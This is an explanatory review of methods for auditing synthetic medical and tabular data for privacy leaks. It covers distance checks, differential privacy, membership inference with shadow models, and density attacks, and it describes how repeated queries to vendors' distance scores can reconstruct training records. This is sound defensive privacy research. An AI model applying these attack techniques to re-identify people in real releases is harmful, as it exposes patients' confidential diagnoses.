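# Auditing Synthetic Data for Memorised or Leaked Information: Methods and Limits

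## What synthetic data generators are and what they can leak

Synthetic data are artificial records that a model produces after learning from real ones. Organisations use them mostly when the real records are too sensitive to share, as medical files and bank transactions usually are. A synthetic data generator (or "generator") is the procedure that takes in real records, called its training records, and produces artificial ones. An audit of synthetic data tests whether the artificial records reveal anything the owner of the real ones meant to keep confidential.

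*Phantoms and Disclosures* by Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) gives the example of a hospital that wants outside researchers to study which treatments work. Sharing the patient records would create privacy and compliance risks. Instead, the hospital runs a generator on them and shares a table of invented patients with the same columns (age, sex, district, diagnosis, treatment and outcome). One real project, the Digital Health Discovery Platform's *Building a synthetic data network in Canada*, is meant to connect hospitals across the country through synthetic data.

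Synthetic data made from real records can leak information about the people in those records, even though no synthetic row belongs to a real person. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025), a long survey of the field, calls the belief that synthetic data are private by nature "a common and dangerous misconception". If a hospital only wants to stress-test a new database, it can ask a language model for a thousand fake rows in the right format without putting any patient at risk. Researchers who want to learn about treatments need more than the right format, so the generator has to use real patient records.

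### How generators work

*TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), a toolbox of attacks on synthetic data, defines a generator as a randomised function from datasets to datasets. In training, a generator typically fits parameters to the real records. In sampling, it then draws artificial records one by one from the probability distribution those parameters describe. Any information about a patient that reaches the output has to pass through the parameters.

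One family of generators uses small tables of counts, called marginals. For example, a two-way marginal might show how many patients in each age band received each treatment. Counting every combination of values across all columns is impractical, since fifteen columns with ten values each give 10<sup>15</sup> cells. As Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025) explain in *Synthetic Tabular Data*, the generator instead picks a few groups of strongly related columns and counts only the combinations within each group. If the designers want a formal privacy guarantee, they add random noise to the counts. The generator then samples invented patients whose data fit the counts. Three well-known examples, PrivBayes, MST and AIM, differ mainly in how they choose which marginals to use.

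Neural generators learn patterns directly from real records. A generative adversarial network, such as CTGAN, trains two networks, one that produces records and another that learns to distinguish them from real ones. A variational autoencoder, such as TVAE, learns to compress a record into a few numbers and rebuild it, then generates new records from random numbers. Diffusion models add noise to real records step by step, train a network to remove it, and then run that network on pure noise. TabDDPM adds noise to each column separately, while its successor TabSyn first compresses the whole row into one representation. None of these designs limits what the network can memorise unless the developer adds one. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025), a survey, notes that TabDiff, another diffusion model for tables, has no formal privacy guarantee.

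Language models are the natural choice for free text such as doctors' notes. The hospital can fine-tune one, which means continuing its training on the hospital's own notes, and then sample new notes from it. GReaT, a generator that Cormode and colleagues describe, does this for tables by writing each row out as text. The hospital can also use a model without fine-tuning it, by putting a real note in the prompt and asking for a rewritten version. That takes less work, but any detail the model leaves unchanged goes straight into the released data.

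### Four things that can leak

The most obvious leak is a copied record. GovTech Singapore's guide *Privacy-preserving Data Synthesis* gives the example of a synthetic patient record nearly identical to a real one, which would expose that person's medical information. A generator can also copy part of a record, such as a phone number or an unusual sentence from a doctor's note, or paraphrase the gist of a case. A match alone proves little, because a generator that has learned what local phone numbers look like will sometimes produce a real one by chance. Amin and colleagues call this a phantom disclosure. In *TAPAS*, Houssiau and colleagues propose testing whether a record is more likely to appear in the output when it was in the training data than when it was not.

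A generator can also reveal that someone's record was in its training data, even if it copies nothing from that record. If all the training records come from an HIV clinic, an employer who works out that a job applicant's record was among them learns the applicant's diagnosis. Trying to determine whether a record was in the training data is called a membership inference attack. According to Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, reliably identifying even a few people in a sensitive medical dataset is already a privacy violation. Auditors like this attack because the attacker needs only a yes or no answer, which anyone who can reconstruct a training record can also give. In a related attack, attribute inference, the attacker knows most of a patient's row and guesses the missing value.

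The release can also leak facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the share of the hospital's patients who caught an infection on the ward. Estimating such a fact from the release is called property inference. It can reveal a secret of the hospital's without exposing any individual patient.

The last kind of leak involves the traits of the generator rather than information about patients. When a language model writes the data, one of its traits can pass to another model that trains on them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, describe a "student" model that comes to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a "teacher" model that prefers owls. The student does not always pick up the trait; *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) says only that it "sometimes" does. This matters to the hospital if other people train models on its synthetic notes,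 even if no real record went into them. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, study the case closest to the hospital's, in which a teacher faithfully paraphrases existing text.

### Why usefulness and leakage are hard to separate

The hospital has no use for an unchanged copy of the training records, which offers no privacy, or for columns filled at random, which preserve none of the real signal. Any synthetic dataset between these extremes keeps some of that signal. Amin and colleagues write that high quality often requires capturing the signals that make the private data sensitive.

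If a hospital has treated four patients with an uncommon disease, changing their details in the synthetic data may hide the pattern a researcher is looking for, but keeping the details may expose the patients. Cormode and colleagues suggest that synthetic data may be the wrong tool in such cases, and that letting researchers work on the real data in a secure environment may be better. Accurate statistics can also expose patients. If the hospital's only patient over 95 has leukaemia, an accurate table of ages against diagnoses reveals that diagnosis to anyone who knows a patient of that age. Houssiau and colleagues warn in *TAPAS* that a generator which reproduces enough statistics of the real data can let an attacker reconstruct records.

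Restricting what the output looks like does not solve this. The older standard of k-anonymity requires every record in a release to match at least k − 1 others. Cormode and colleagues point out that a generator can satisfy it by outputting each real record k times.

A better criterion is that a release leaks information about a person only to the extent that it would have come out differently without their record. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms her, but her participation does not, because her premiums would have risen whether or not her data were in the study. Similarly, a synthetic table may show that a drug fails in patients over seventy. This affects every such patient, including those never treated at the hospital, but learning such facts is the purpose of the research.

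### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns this comparison into mathematics. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, meaning that they are the same except that one contains a record the other lacks. A randomised procedure M, here the generator, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

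The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any output of the generator, and smaller values are stricter. The number δ is a small allowance for that limit to fail, and practitioners usually set it below one divided by the number of records.

Suppose that, without Mary's record, there is a 1% chance that the synthetic table contains a woman of her age with her rare diagnosis. Take δ = 0. With ε = 1, the factor e<sup>ε</sup> is about 2.72, so adding her record can raise the chance to at most 2.72%. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so adding her record cannot lower the chance below 0.37%. Someone who sees such a row therefore learns very little about whether Mary was a patient. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the inequality allows her record to raise the chance from 1% to almost 100%.

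Practitioners accept larger values of ε than this arithmetic would suggest. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the field regards values below ten as reasonable and values below one as strong, but they also describe the formal protection at ε = 10 as almost vacuous. These statements are compatible because the guarantee covers the worst possible dataset and an attacker who knows every other record, and real attackers are weaker. An audit can measure how much weaker. Audits also catch programming errors that silently void the guarantee.

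The strength of the protection depends heavily on what counts as one record. If Mary was admitted eight times and the hospital protects each admission separately, her combined protection is much weaker than the stated ε implies (in the simplest case, her total ε is eight times the stated value). Differential privacy also leaves some secrets unprotected, such as the ward's infection rate, which hardly changes when one patient is removed from the data. A differentially private generator may therefore reproduce that rate quite accurately.

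### What an auditor has to work with

In a data-only audit, the auditor sees only the released synthetic data, not the generator. The literature calls this no-box access. Definitions of black-box access vary. Cormode and colleagues define it as the ability to draw more samples from the trained generator, while *TAPAS* defines it as the ability to run the whole procedure, including training, on any dataset the attacker chooses. The second kind of access is much more powerful, because the attacker can train copies of the generator, called shadow models, with and without a given record and compare their outputs. White-box access adds the trained parameters.

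Researchers disagree about which of these a real attacker would have. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) holds that the conditions for black-box and white-box attacks are typically not met in practice. In *TAPAS*, Houssiau and colleagues defend the black-box assumption as good security practice. Their assumption seems safer whenever the hospital has used an open-source generator, since an attacker can download the same one.

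The hospital's own auditor can usually get access to everything, so the auditor chooses how much to use based on which attacker to imitate. Ponomareva and colleagues compare the two main options, auditing the data and auditing the model that generated it. Auditing the data matches what outsiders will see and works for any generator, but the auditor has to repeat it for every new release. Auditing the model tests against a stronger attacker, and a pass covers any amount of data sampled from that model, but a weakness in the model may never show up in the data.

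Besides access, the auditor needs real records for comparison. Holdout records come from the same source as the training records, but the hospital withholds them from the generator. They serve as a control group. If an attack works equally well on these patients, it is exploiting general patterns rather than a leak. The hospital has to set the holdout records aside before training, ideally at random. If it has already trained the generator on every patient, it has no control group. Auxiliary data are other real records from a similar source that an attacker might plausibly have, and they can be used to train the shadow models. A shortage of auxiliary data can limit the audit. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) states that the strongest membership attacks need hundreds of training runs and several times as much auxiliary data as training data.

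### Counting an attack's successes

A membership inference attack usually gives each person a score, and the attacker names everyone above some threshold as a member, meaning someone whose record was used. The true positive rate is the share of members the attacker names, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members the attacker names. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in the hospital's data. At a loose threshold, the attack has a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10%. It flags 500 members and 900 non-members, so most of the list is wrong. At a strict threshold, the rates are 5% and 0.1%, and the attack flags 50 members and 9 non-members. The attacker can act on this shorter list because most of the people on it are members.

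The AUC (area under the curve) summarises an attack's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the attack scores a random training record above a random non-training record, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. Carlini and colleagues object to using it to measure privacy and compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but the second is practically useless, while the first completely exposes one person in a thousand despite an AUC barely above 0.5. The AUC obscures this exposure partly because it includes thresholds at which the attack would wrongly flag more than half of non-members, which no attacker would use.

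Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. Ponomareva and colleagues give 1% as their example. The choice depends partly on the number of holdout records. With 500 records, 0.1% is half a record, so the auditor cannot measure a false positive rate that low.

### The questions behind the audits

One kind of audit begins before any data exist. Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Auditable Synthetic Data Generation*, propose that the hospital and the researchers first agree on which statistics the generator may use and write them on a generator card. The auditor then checks the generator against the card. The other audits start from one of the leaks or from the privacy guarantee itself, and the questions are these:

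- Distance check: are the synthetic records closer to the training records than to the holdout records?
- Membership inference: can an outsider tell whether a given person's record was among the training records?
- Bound on privacy loss: given how well an attack did, what is the smallest ε the generator can have?
- Canary test: does an artificial record, planted in the training data beforehand, leave a trace in the output?
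- Disclosure test: do rare details of training patients turn up in the output more often than rare details of holdout patients?
- Property inference: which confidential facts about the whole dataset can an outsider estimate?
- Generator card audit: does anything besides the approved statistics affect the output?
- Trait test: does a model that trains on the data take on a trait of the model that wrote them?

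## Distance checks between synthetic and training records

The simplest audit measures how close the synthetic records are to the real ones. If the hospital's generator has copied patient records, some synthetic rows will be unusually close to training records. The standard measure, distance to closest record (DCR), is the distance from a synthetic record to the training record most like it. The auditor needs the synthetic data, the training records and some holdout records, but does not need to run the generator.

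### How the check works

The auditor first chooses how to measure the distance between two rows. For categories such as district or diagnosis, a common choice is the Hamming distance, which counts the columns in which the rows differ. For numbers such as age, it is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance. When a table has both kinds of column, auditors typically add the two distances, as Yao, Krčo and colleagues note in *The DCR Delusion* (2025).

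Recent papers measure distance in quite different ways. *CoRTeC* (2026) adds up the absolute differences over all fifteen columns of its table, while *CDMD* (2026) uses Gower's distance, which handles numbers and categories together. *Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) uses only the numerical columns, which would leave out the diagnosis in the hospital's table.

The auditor then finds the nearest training record for each synthetic record. In symbols, the distance from a record x to the training set T is

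$$d(x,T)=\min_{t\in T}\operatorname{dist}(x,t).$$

Like an exact match, a small distance can arise by chance, so the auditor also measures the distance from the holdout records to the training records. According to *Benchmarking Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), synthetic records should be as close to the training records as holdout records are, but no closer.

Auditors turn this principle into a pass rule in several ways:

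- Percentile rule: the auditor takes the 5th percentile of d(x,T) over the synthetic records and again over the holdout records. The release passes if the synthetic figure is at least as large.
- Exact matches: the release passes if the share of synthetic records identical to a training record is no higher than the same share for holdout records.
- Nearest-neighbour ratio: the auditor divides the distance to the nearest training record by the distance to the second nearest. A low ratio means that a synthetic record resembles one particular person. The auditor then compares 5th percentiles as before.
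- Share closer to training: the auditor counts the synthetic records that are closer to a training record than to any holdout record, and splits ties evenly. Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, proposed this rule, under which a safe release should score about 50%.

The 50% target holds only if the training and holdout sets are the same size. In *Synth-MIA*, Ward, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained generators on 80% of each dataset, and the average share was near 75% for every generator. A synthetic record's nearest neighbour is more likely to be in the larger set, so this result is not a sign of copying. *CoRTeC* avoids the problem by comparing its 6,513 holdout rows with 6,513 randomly chosen training rows.

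### A worked example

Suppose the hospital has eight patients. It trains the generator on four of them and holds out the other four.

| Record | Age | District | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training A | 40s | North | asthma | inhaler |
| Training B | 60s | South | diabetes | tablets |
| Training C | 60s | North | diabetes | insulin |
| Training D | 30s | East | Fabry disease | infusion |
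| Holdout E | 40s | South | asthma | inhaler |
| Holdout F | 60s | South | diabetes | insulin |
| Holdout G | 70s | North | diabetes | tablets |
| Holdout H | 30s | East | asthma | tablets |

The generator produces four synthetic records. The last two columns give each record's Hamming distance to the nearest training record and to the nearest holdout record.

| Synthetic record | Age | District | Diagnosis | Treatment | To training | To holdout |
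|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40s | North | asthma | tablets | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 70s | South | diabetes | tablets | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 60s | North | diabetes | tablets | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 60s | South | Fabry disease | insulin | 2 | 1 |

Record 1 differs from training record A only in treatment, and from every holdout record in at least two columns, so it is closer to the training data. Records 2 and 3 are equally close to both datasets, and record 4 is closer to the holdout data. Counting each tie as half, the share closer to the training data is (1 + ½ + ½ + 0) / 4 = 50%, which is a perfect score.

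The release passes the other rules too. No synthetic record matches a training record exactly. With only four rows, the 5th percentile is the smallest value. The smallest distance to the training set is 1 for both the synthetic records and the holdout records, whose distances are 1, 1, 2 and 2. The smallest nearest-neighbour ratio is 1/3 in both groups. Some auditors compare averages instead of percentiles. The release would fail that rule because the average distance is 1.25 for the synthetic records and 1.5 for the holdout records.

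Yet record 4 exposes patient D, the only patient with Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. If the generator takes its list of diagnoses from the training records, it could not have produced record 4 without D's record. The distance check misses the leak because record 4 resembles D in only one of four columns. Record 4 even improves the release's score, since its nearest neighbour is a holdout record.

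### Membership attacks on releases that passed

Yao and colleagues investigated how often synthetic datasets pass distance checks but still leak information. They used three public tables: Adult (48,842 records from the 1994 US census), Bank (45,211 records from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign) and a sample of 569,741 records from the 2011 census of England and Wales. On each table they ran CTGAN, BayNet (which models how columns depend on one another) and IndHist (which samples each column separately). They generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets across the nine combinations. A dataset passed only if it met the percentile, exact-match and nearest-neighbour rules.

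Every dataset passed in seven of the nine combinations. The other two both involved BayNet, and 12% of datasets failed on the UK census and 0.4% on Bank.

The team then ran a membership inference attack on the same datasets. In each combination, they targeted the 100 records that looked most vulnerable, using 1,000 shadow models for each. In most combinations, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant fraction of these records, and 0.8 or more for some. On the UK census, some of BayNet's datasets failed the check, but the attack did equally well with or without them.

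To see whether only unusual people were at risk, the study attacked all 1,000 training records for one combination of generator and dataset, BayNet on Adult. Every synthetic dataset passed the distance check, but the attack scored at least 0.8 on 54 of the records and at least 0.6 on 200. No dataset failed when the pass rule used any other percentile between 0 and 10 instead of the 5th.

Newer generators gave similar results. The team trained ten TabDDPM models and ten models of ClavaDDPM, a diffusion model for linked tables, on a Czech bank's records. All twenty releases passed the distance checks. On most of them, an attack that used only generated data identified more than 5% of the training records with no false positives. An attack with access to the model's parameters identified more than 20% on all ten TabDDPM releases and on more than half of the ClavaDDPM releases. Each test included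 only 200 records from outside the training data, so the actual false positive rate could still be around 1%.

Some developers rank generators by their average DCR, treating larger distances as better privacy. For the diffusion models, Yao and colleagues found correlations of −0.03 to 0.47 between average DCR and attack success. The correlation should be negative if larger distances mean better privacy, but at 0.47, attacks tended to do better as the distance grew.

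The BayNet experiment on Adult used only 1,000 training records, and Ward and colleagues found that smaller training sets tend to leak more. The attacker also needed a thousand shadow models and a supply of similar real records. A large hospital release might therefore leak less than the releases in these experiments. But the distance check is meant to distinguish releases that leak from those that do not, and it passed almost all the releases tested here.

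### Why leaks escape the check

One person's record can slightly influence many synthetic rows without any of them being close to it. The attack on BayNet and CTGAN exploits this by counting how many synthetic rows match the target record on various subsets of columns and comparing these counts with those from its shadow models.

A single column can be enough to expose a record. The most exposed record in the study, with an AUC of 0.94, belonged to the only person in Adult whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". CTGAN models produced that country in 92% of their datasets when trained on this record, and never when trained without it. The synthetic rows with that country were not the closest to the person's real record, because the distance gave equal weight to all the other columns.

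Percentiles and averages can also hide a small number of copies. Suppose a generator copies 500 patients' records exactly into a release of 50,000 rows, and half of the other 49,500 rows are closer to the training data than to the holdout data. The share closer to training is then (500 + 24,750) / 50,000 = 50.5%. The generators that Platzer and Reutterer considered safe in their experiments scored between 49.5% and 52.4%, so the 500 copied records would go unnoticed.

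Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, constructed more extreme cases. One release contained every outlier in the training data, barely altered, along with a huge number of copies of one ordinary point. It passed the percentile, exact-match and nearest-neighbour rules. A copy of the holdout set also passed all three, even though releasing it published half of the real records.

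An inaccurate generator can also pass because the percentile rule and its averaging variant compare synthetic records with real ones, so errors that move synthetic records away from everybody make the release look safer. Platzer and Reutterer copied training records from a table of credit-card customers and replaced about half of the values with values from other people. The altered copies differed from their nearest training record in 8.92 columns on average, while real unseen records differed in 8.66, so a comparison of averages would pass them. But 90.1% of the altered copies were closer to a training record than to a holdout record. The share rule detects this because it measures both distances from the same synthetic row.

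The check can also raise false alarms. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) notes that when real records cluster together, a synthetic record can be very close to one of them even if the generator learned nothing from it. Comparing with holdout records largely solves this, but a generator that produces only very typical patients may still fail the percentile rule, because typical patients have close neighbours in any dataset.

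Deleting synthetic rows that are too close to real ones can worsen leakage, because in a large enough release the missing rows leave visible holes around the real records. Ganev and De Cristofaro showed this on a two-column table by drawing 100,000 synthetic datasets from the true distribution, without training any generator on the real records. After they filtered out the close matches, the holes revealed every outlier in the training data.

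### Leakage through published scores

The results of a distance check can leak information because the auditor computes them from the training records. Ganev and De Cristofaro examined twelve companies that sell synthetic data tools, seven of which used DCR. Some let customers generate datasets, modify them and have them scored as often as they like. The scores contain no random noise, so if two nearly identical datasets score differently, the difference must come from the rows that changed.

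In the experiments, two such queries were enough to tell whether a given person's record was in the training data. The attack had an AUC of 1.00 against all five generators and took less than a second. Three established membership attacks on the same record had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.95 and took 1 to 124 hours. With many more queries, the researchers reconstructed whole records, recovering 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data across five datasets.

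This leak does not depend on what the generator has memorised. On a reduced version of the Adult dataset, the attack recovered all 192 outliers even when the generator filled each column with random values. It also recovered more than 95% of its targets from differentially private generators with ε as low as 0.1, because the privacy guarantee covered the generator but not the scores.

The attack depends on repeated access to numerical scores. With a single scored release, the researchers recovered 8% to 17% of the outliers in the small Adult table, but most of their guesses were wrong. They recovered no outliers in the other datasets. They argue that an attacker could in principle still reconstruct records that closely resemble real ones if a company published only "pass" or "fail", but their experiments used the scores.

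A hospital that runs the check once and keeps the scores private largely avoids this problem. A company could instead add noise to every score it returns, but each score would use up part of a limited privacy budget, so the company could not offer unlimited scoring. Ganev worked for Hazy, one of the twelve companies, during the research, and also co-wrote *The DCR Delusion*.

### What distance checks do detect

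The main advantage of distance checks is their speed. Scassola and colleagues computed DCR in under 0.2 seconds, while their shadow-model attack on one record required 1,200 training runs. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) gives the example of a company that releases new synthetic data every week from billions of records and has no time to train hundreds of extra generators before each release.

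Distance checks also detect gross copying. When Platzer and Reutterer replaced 10% of the values in copied training records, between 94% and 99% of the copies were closer to the training data than to the held-out data. The share rule also flagged a real generator, the R package synthpop, which scored 58% to 60% on all four of their tables. The other six generators, including one made by Platzer's employer, MOSTLY AI, scored close to 50%. Because the researchers had split the real records at random, synthpop's result is very unlikely to be due to chance. A clear failure under this rule is strong evidence that the generator has kept details of its training records.

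*Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* makes the broadest experimental case for distance checks, using tests that deliberately added leakage to see which measures responded. One test started with real records that were not in the training data and mixed in more and more training records, until the released data contained all of them. Another overfitted RealTabFormer, a language-model generator, until its error on unseen data was about twice the minimum. The experiments used the Adult dataset, hospital records from Texas and the 1940 US census.

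The table gives the scores at the highest level of leakage. Without deliberate leakage, all these scores were below 0.1. The singling-out attack guesses combinations of values that only one real person has, and the linkage attack tries to match two halves of a person's record. The density attack, DOMIAS, looks for regions where synthetic records are more densely packed than real ones.

| Measure | Adult, copied | Texas, copied | Census, copied | Adult, overfitted | Texas, overfitted | Census, overfitted |
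|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| DCR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Singling-out attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Linkage attack | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Density attack | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The scores use different scales, so they are best compared by how far each one rises. DCR responded to overfitting in every column. Counting exact matches missed almost all of the overfitting on the Texas data, where the generator seems to have produced near copies instead of perfect ones. DCR still distinguished overfitted generators from normal ones after the researchers removed up to 10% of the outliers, although this removal weakened most of the attacks on the Texas data. A third test varied ε in differentially private generators, but it was uninformative because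 the generators produced such poor data.

The paper concludes that distance measures correlate strongly with attacks and may be preferable because they are faster and more stable. But its experiments mostly involved the kind of leak that DCR detects best. The leak in the first test consisted of copied records, and the exact-match scores of 0.87 and 0.94 show that the overfitted generator was also mostly copying. The researchers, several of whom work for the synthetic data company Aindo, also left out shadow-model attacks.

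Scassola and colleagues, who also work for Aindo, did include them and used ordinary generators. DCR consistently indicated a risk in 3 of 33 combinations of dataset and generator. A shadow-model attack on the most unusual record did so in 19 of the 21 combinations they had the resources to test. On the Adult dataset, PrivBayes with very weak privacy protection (ε = 1000) got a DCR score of 0.34, which counts as safe because it is below 0.5, but the attack reached an AUC of 0.80.

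Shadow models do not explain the whole disagreement. Ward and colleagues used only attacks that work without access to the generator, on 48 datasets and nine generators. The share of synthetic records closer to training than to holdout data had a correlation of 0.225 with the AUC of the best attack, so one explains about 5% of the variation in the other. Their unequal training and holdout sets may have weakened the correlation somewhat. A more basic reason is probably that ordinary generators leak much less than the deliberately broken ones, and DCR is too coarse to detect the difference.

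Distance checks therefore work best as a first screen. If a release clearly fails the share rule, the hospital can reject it within seconds, and if it passes, the auditor moves on to stronger attacks. *CoRTeC* reports DCR alongside four membership attacks, and also tests those attacks on 900 real training rows disguised as synthetic data, to check that they could detect copying at all.

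## Membership inference attacks on synthetic tables

Membership inference attacks can find leaks that distance checks miss. Some use the released data alone or with auxiliary data, while the strongest require running the generator many times.

### The membership game

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020), in *Synthetic Data*, define success through a game between an attacker and the data holder, here the hospital:

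1. The attacker chooses a target record, say Mary's.
2. The hospital draws n − 1 other records at random from the population and tosses a coin. On heads it adds Mary's record, and on tails it adds someone else's.
3. The hospital trains the generator on these n records and hands over a synthetic dataset.
4. The attacker guesses how the coin landed.

The attacker's advantage is

$$\text{Adv}=2\Pr[\text{correct guess}]-1,$$

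which equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Guessing at random gives 0, being right three times in four gives 0.5, and certainty gives 1.

Because the game repeats with the same target, the result describes one person's risk. An AUC of 0.8 for Mary means the attack has an 80% chance of giving a higher score to a release made with her record than to one made without it. Other attacks score many people against a single release, and their AUC is an average over those people. The two AUCs are easy to confuse, but a generator can do well on one and badly on the other.

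### Shadow models

The attacker cannot see the hospital's coin but can play both sides of the game at home, given the generator's software and some auxiliary data. The attack has five steps:

1. Build datasets. The attacker draws many sets of n records from the auxiliary data and makes a second version of each that includes Mary's record.
2. Train a shadow model on every set, draw a synthetic dataset from it, and label that dataset "with Mary" or "without Mary".
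3. Extract features, which means reducing each synthetic dataset to a short list of numbers, such as the average of every column.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from those numbers.
5. Compute the same numbers from the hospital's real release and give them to the classifier.

The attack's success depends on the third step. A table of a thousand rows contains so many numbers that one person's effect disappears among the random differences between runs. The attacker therefore needs a feature that Mary's record changes, and that change must appear in the generator's output.

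Stadler and colleagues tried three sets of features: summary statistics for each column, counts of the values in each column, and correlations between pairs of columns. They attacked IndHist, BayNet and CTGAN on the Adult data and on hospital records from Texas. The training sets and releases had 1,000 records each, and the attacker had 10,000 auxiliary records and ten shadow models. Each dataset had ten targets, five chosen at random and five with rare categories or extreme numerical values.

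The attack had almost no advantage on the random targets, but with summary statistics as features, its average advantage exceeded 0.2 on four of the five unusual Texas patients. For one of them, it exceeded 0.995 against CTGAN, so the attacker could almost always tell whether that patient's record was in the data.

A hospital cannot work out who is at risk just from what a generator is designed to preserve. IndHist samples every column separately, so it should not preserve correlations. But when the attack on the Adult dataset used correlations instead of summary statistics, its highest advantage against IndHist rose from 0.36 to more than 0.68, and a different person became the most exposed.

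The attack also exposed faults in two differentially private generators, PrivBayes and PATEGAN (a generative adversarial network with privacy protection). With ε = 0.1, the advantage should be at most e<sup>0.1</sup> − 1, or about 0.105, but it was above 0.9 for two of the five unusual Texas patients. The software had read the categories and numerical ranges directly from the real data, a step the privacy guarantee did not cover. A rare category could therefore appear in the output only if the patient who had it was in the training data. When the researchers supplied this information separately, the advantage was within the limit for most targets but still exceeded it for a few.

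### Counting queries

The features above are the same for every target. In *TAPAS*, Houssiau and colleagues instead chose features that concern the target specifically. For a target t and a set of columns C, the feature is the share of synthetic rows that match t on all of those columns:

$$q_C(S)=\frac{\left|\{x\in S : x_j=t_j \text{ for every } j\in C\}\right|}{|S|}.$$

Patient D from the distance-check example is in their 30s, comes from the East district and receives infusions for Fabry disease. None of the four synthetic rows matches D on both age and district, so that query gives 0. One row has Fabry disease, so the query on diagnosis alone gives 1/4. The classifier learns from the shadow models that this share is zero whenever D's record is missing from the training data, so the row that passed the distance check reveals that D's record was included.

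Houssiau and colleagues tested these features on MST with ε = 10, using training sets of 500 records from the UK census. They gave the attacker all 499 other records, which is an extreme amount of knowledge. They trained the attack on 1,000 synthetic datasets and tested it on 2,500 more. It reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for the attack by Stadler and colleagues. Counts of this kind were also used in the attack that exposed records in BayNet and CTGAN releases that had passed every distance check.

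### Why outliers are most exposed

Suppose a release normally contains about 400 asthma patients, and this number varies by roughly 20 between runs of the generator. Adding one asthma patient to the training data would then have no visible effect. But a unique diagnosis, such as patient D's, changes the count for that diagnosis from 0 to 1, so a single synthetic row can reveal that the patient was in the training data.

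Since each shadow-model attack usually tests one person, auditors have to choose their targets carefully. Stadler and colleagues picked unusual records by hand. In *TAPAS*, Houssiau and colleagues chose the least likely of 1,000 random records, calculating likelihood as if the columns were independent. This method finds people with rare values but can miss people whose individually common values form an unusual combination, such as a 30-year-old with dementia. In a 2023 study, Meeus and colleagues measured each record's average distance to its nearest neighbours and picked the most isolated one.

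Scassola and colleagues used this third method and also attacked a more typical record, the one with median isolation. The table shows some of their AUCs for training sets of 1,000 records. The California dataset contains house prices and related figures from the 1990 census, all numerical.

| Dataset | Generator | Most isolated record | Median record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | BayNet | 0.83 | 0.82 |
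| Adult | CTGAN | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| UK census | BayNet | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| UK census | synthpop | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| California | CTGAN | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| California | PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| California | synthpop | 0.86 | 0.47 |

On California, the attack reliably identified the isolated record but performed at about chance level on the median one. PrivBayes gave hardly any more protection at ε = 10 than at ε = 1000, where the attack's AUC on the isolated record was 0.84. Because the extra noise made so little difference, the leak may come from a part of the method that adds no noise. Column ranges taken from the real data, the fault that Stadler and colleagues found, would fit this pattern.

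An audit of random patients can therefore miss the people most at risk. Auditing a single outlier reveals little about everyone else and may not even find the worst case, since the most exposed person can change with the generator and the features the attacker uses. An auditor who can run several attacks should include typical patients and several kinds of outlier.

### Comparing densities

An attacker who does not know which generator the hospital used cannot train shadow models. One alternative is the density attack DOMIAS, published in 2023. It divides the density of synthetic records around the target x by the density of the general population there:

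$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_S(x)}{p_R(x)}.$$

Here p<sub>S</sub> is estimated from the synthetic data and p<sub>R</sub> from auxiliary data. A generator that has overfitted produces too many records near its training records, which raises the ratio. Consider three people and the share of records close to each:

| Person | Synthetic records nearby | Auxiliary records nearby | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical patient | 2.00% | 2.00% | 1 |
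| Unusual patient 1 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 5 |
| Unusual patient 2 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 |

The first unusual patient is the most likely to have been in the training data, because they have five times as many synthetic neighbours as expected. The typical patient has by far the most synthetic neighbours, but that profile is equally common in the population. Someone who looked only at the synthetic data would therefore suspect the typical patient instead.

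A related attack, Gen-LRA, reverses the question: would the synthetic data be less surprising if the target's record were part of the population sample? Ward and colleagues describe it in *Synth-MIA*. The attacker fits a density model to the auxiliary data R, fits it again with x added, and calculates how much the addition raises the likelihood of the synthetic records:

$$\prod_{s}\frac{p_{R+x}(s)}{p_R(s)}.$$

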